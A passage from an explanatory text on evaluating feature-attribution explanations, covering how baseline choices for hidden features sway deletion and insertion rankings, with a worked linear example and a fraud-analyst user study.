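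In *Back to the Baseline* (2024, manuscript released in December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, an image classifier, with a wider range of replacements. They hid pixels in 11 ways, including zeros, means, random noise, shuffled pixels and partial removal of the image's frequencies. The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement that an evaluator could pick one to favour a particular method. The ranking was also unstable for a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier.

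The problem arises even in a linear model. Replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's coefficient. The best deletion order therefore ranks features by $w_i x_i$, the score that input × slope and integrated gradients give. Replacing the feature with its mean $\mu_i$ instead lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which can change the order.

Suppose the output is $x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is (3, 1). If hidden features are set to zero, hiding $x_1$ lowers the output by 3 and hiding $x_2$ lowers it by 2, so $x_1$ should come first. If they are set to their means of 2.5 and 0, hiding $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.5 and hiding $x_2$ lowers it by 2, so $x_2$ should come first. Both orders correctly describe the model, but they compare the input with different reference points.

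Picard and colleagues also consider adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, and claim that the best scores are then the coefficients $w_i$ alone. This claim seems to have the wrong sign. The noise changes the output by $+w_i/2$ on average, so starting with the features that have the largest coefficients raises the output, while a deletion test gives a better score when the output falls. Ranking by coefficient would be right if the noise lowered the features. With either sign, the best order depends only on the coefficients and not on the input's values, which supports their main point.

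Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not think this makes insertion reliable. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. They argue that insertion starts from a fully hidden image, so it favours methods that quickly make the image look familiar again, whatever the replacement.

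Keep positive also starts with every feature hidden, so this criticism could apply to it, to an extent that depends on how the features are hidden. Mean masking starts from an average patient who may not resemble any real one. Resampling whole rows starts from real training rows, and unfamiliar inputs appear only once the evaluator combines some of the patient's values with a row's. Picard and colleagues tested only images, so it remains an open question how much of a keep-positive area comes from unfamiliar patient records.

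More realistic replacements can cause a different problem by restoring the information the evaluator meant to hide. In one example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow in the background. When the evaluator hides the snow, a generative model fills the gap with more snow because it fits the rest of the picture. The classifier's output therefore hardly changes, and the snow wrongly appears unimportant. Imputation can likewise make a laboratory value appear unimportant when the other measurements predict it well.

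Picard and colleagues found that existing replacements for hidden pixels involve a trade-off between removing information and keeping images similar to the training data. They propose a new replacement, an image optimised so that the activations entering the network's last layer are zero. It removed more information than the alternatives while staying closer to the training data. But it depends on the model, so comparing two networks would mean hiding pixels differently in each.

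### An audit with fraud analysts

The studies described so far judge explanations by what happens to a model's output. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) also asked whether the scores predict how useful an explanation is to its reader. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they treat hidden features. They tested these on five datasets, including real financial transactions, with both logistic regression and an ensemble of trees. In total, 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews.

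Reviewers saw the case, the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, an explanation. They then decided whether the case was risky and reported how confident they were and how clear the explanation was. All eight versions used the same layout.

The insertion and deletion tests measured the model's uncertainty (its entropy) instead of its output. If $H(x^{(k)})$ is the uncertainty after the evaluator removes the top $k$ of $d$ features, the deletion score is

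$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{H(x^{(k)}) - H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)}) - H(x^{(0)})}$$

A low score means that the model quickly becomes uncertain. Unlike keep positive, this score doesn't show whether the output rose or fell. If removing a feature changes the probability of fraud from 0.95 to 0.05, the output falls sharply but the uncertainty stays the same.

The table shows the average scores and the effects on the reviewers. The effects are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, and confidence is relative to no explanation.

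| Version | What replaces hidden features | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | Means | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Random values from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values from whole rows | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Values from separate columns | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
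| Conditional | Values from rows similar to the case | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a chosen output | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from rows with certain outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the filtered conditional version had the best insertion score, yet reviewers found these two the least clear. They rated the joint-marginal version the clearest, although its insertion score tied for the lowest. Across the eight versions, the rank correlation between insertion score and clarity is about −0.67. Eight versions are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the table shows no sign of a positive one.

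Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested the relationship case by case, controlling for case difficulty and the reviewer's experience. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. They conclude that such metrics are useful for debugging but cannot replace user studies.

No version reliably improved the accuracy of reviewers' decisions, but several made reviewers more confident. Conditional explanations, for example, raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%. The researchers warn that explanations could therefore lead people to rely too much on a model. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. For the joint-marginal version, the odds ratio was 1.19, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

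The deletion scores also need some caution, because they range only from 0.11 to 0.20 and their standard deviations are mostly around 0.1. The zero baseline's lead could be another case of the explanation and the test using the same reference, if the test replaced removed features with zeros.

The reviewers did not see exact Shapley values, because the researchers trained a separate model for each version to predict them quickly. The top predicted feature matched the one from a more careful calculation in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. Those last two versions raised confidence the most, even though their explanations often put the wrong feature first.
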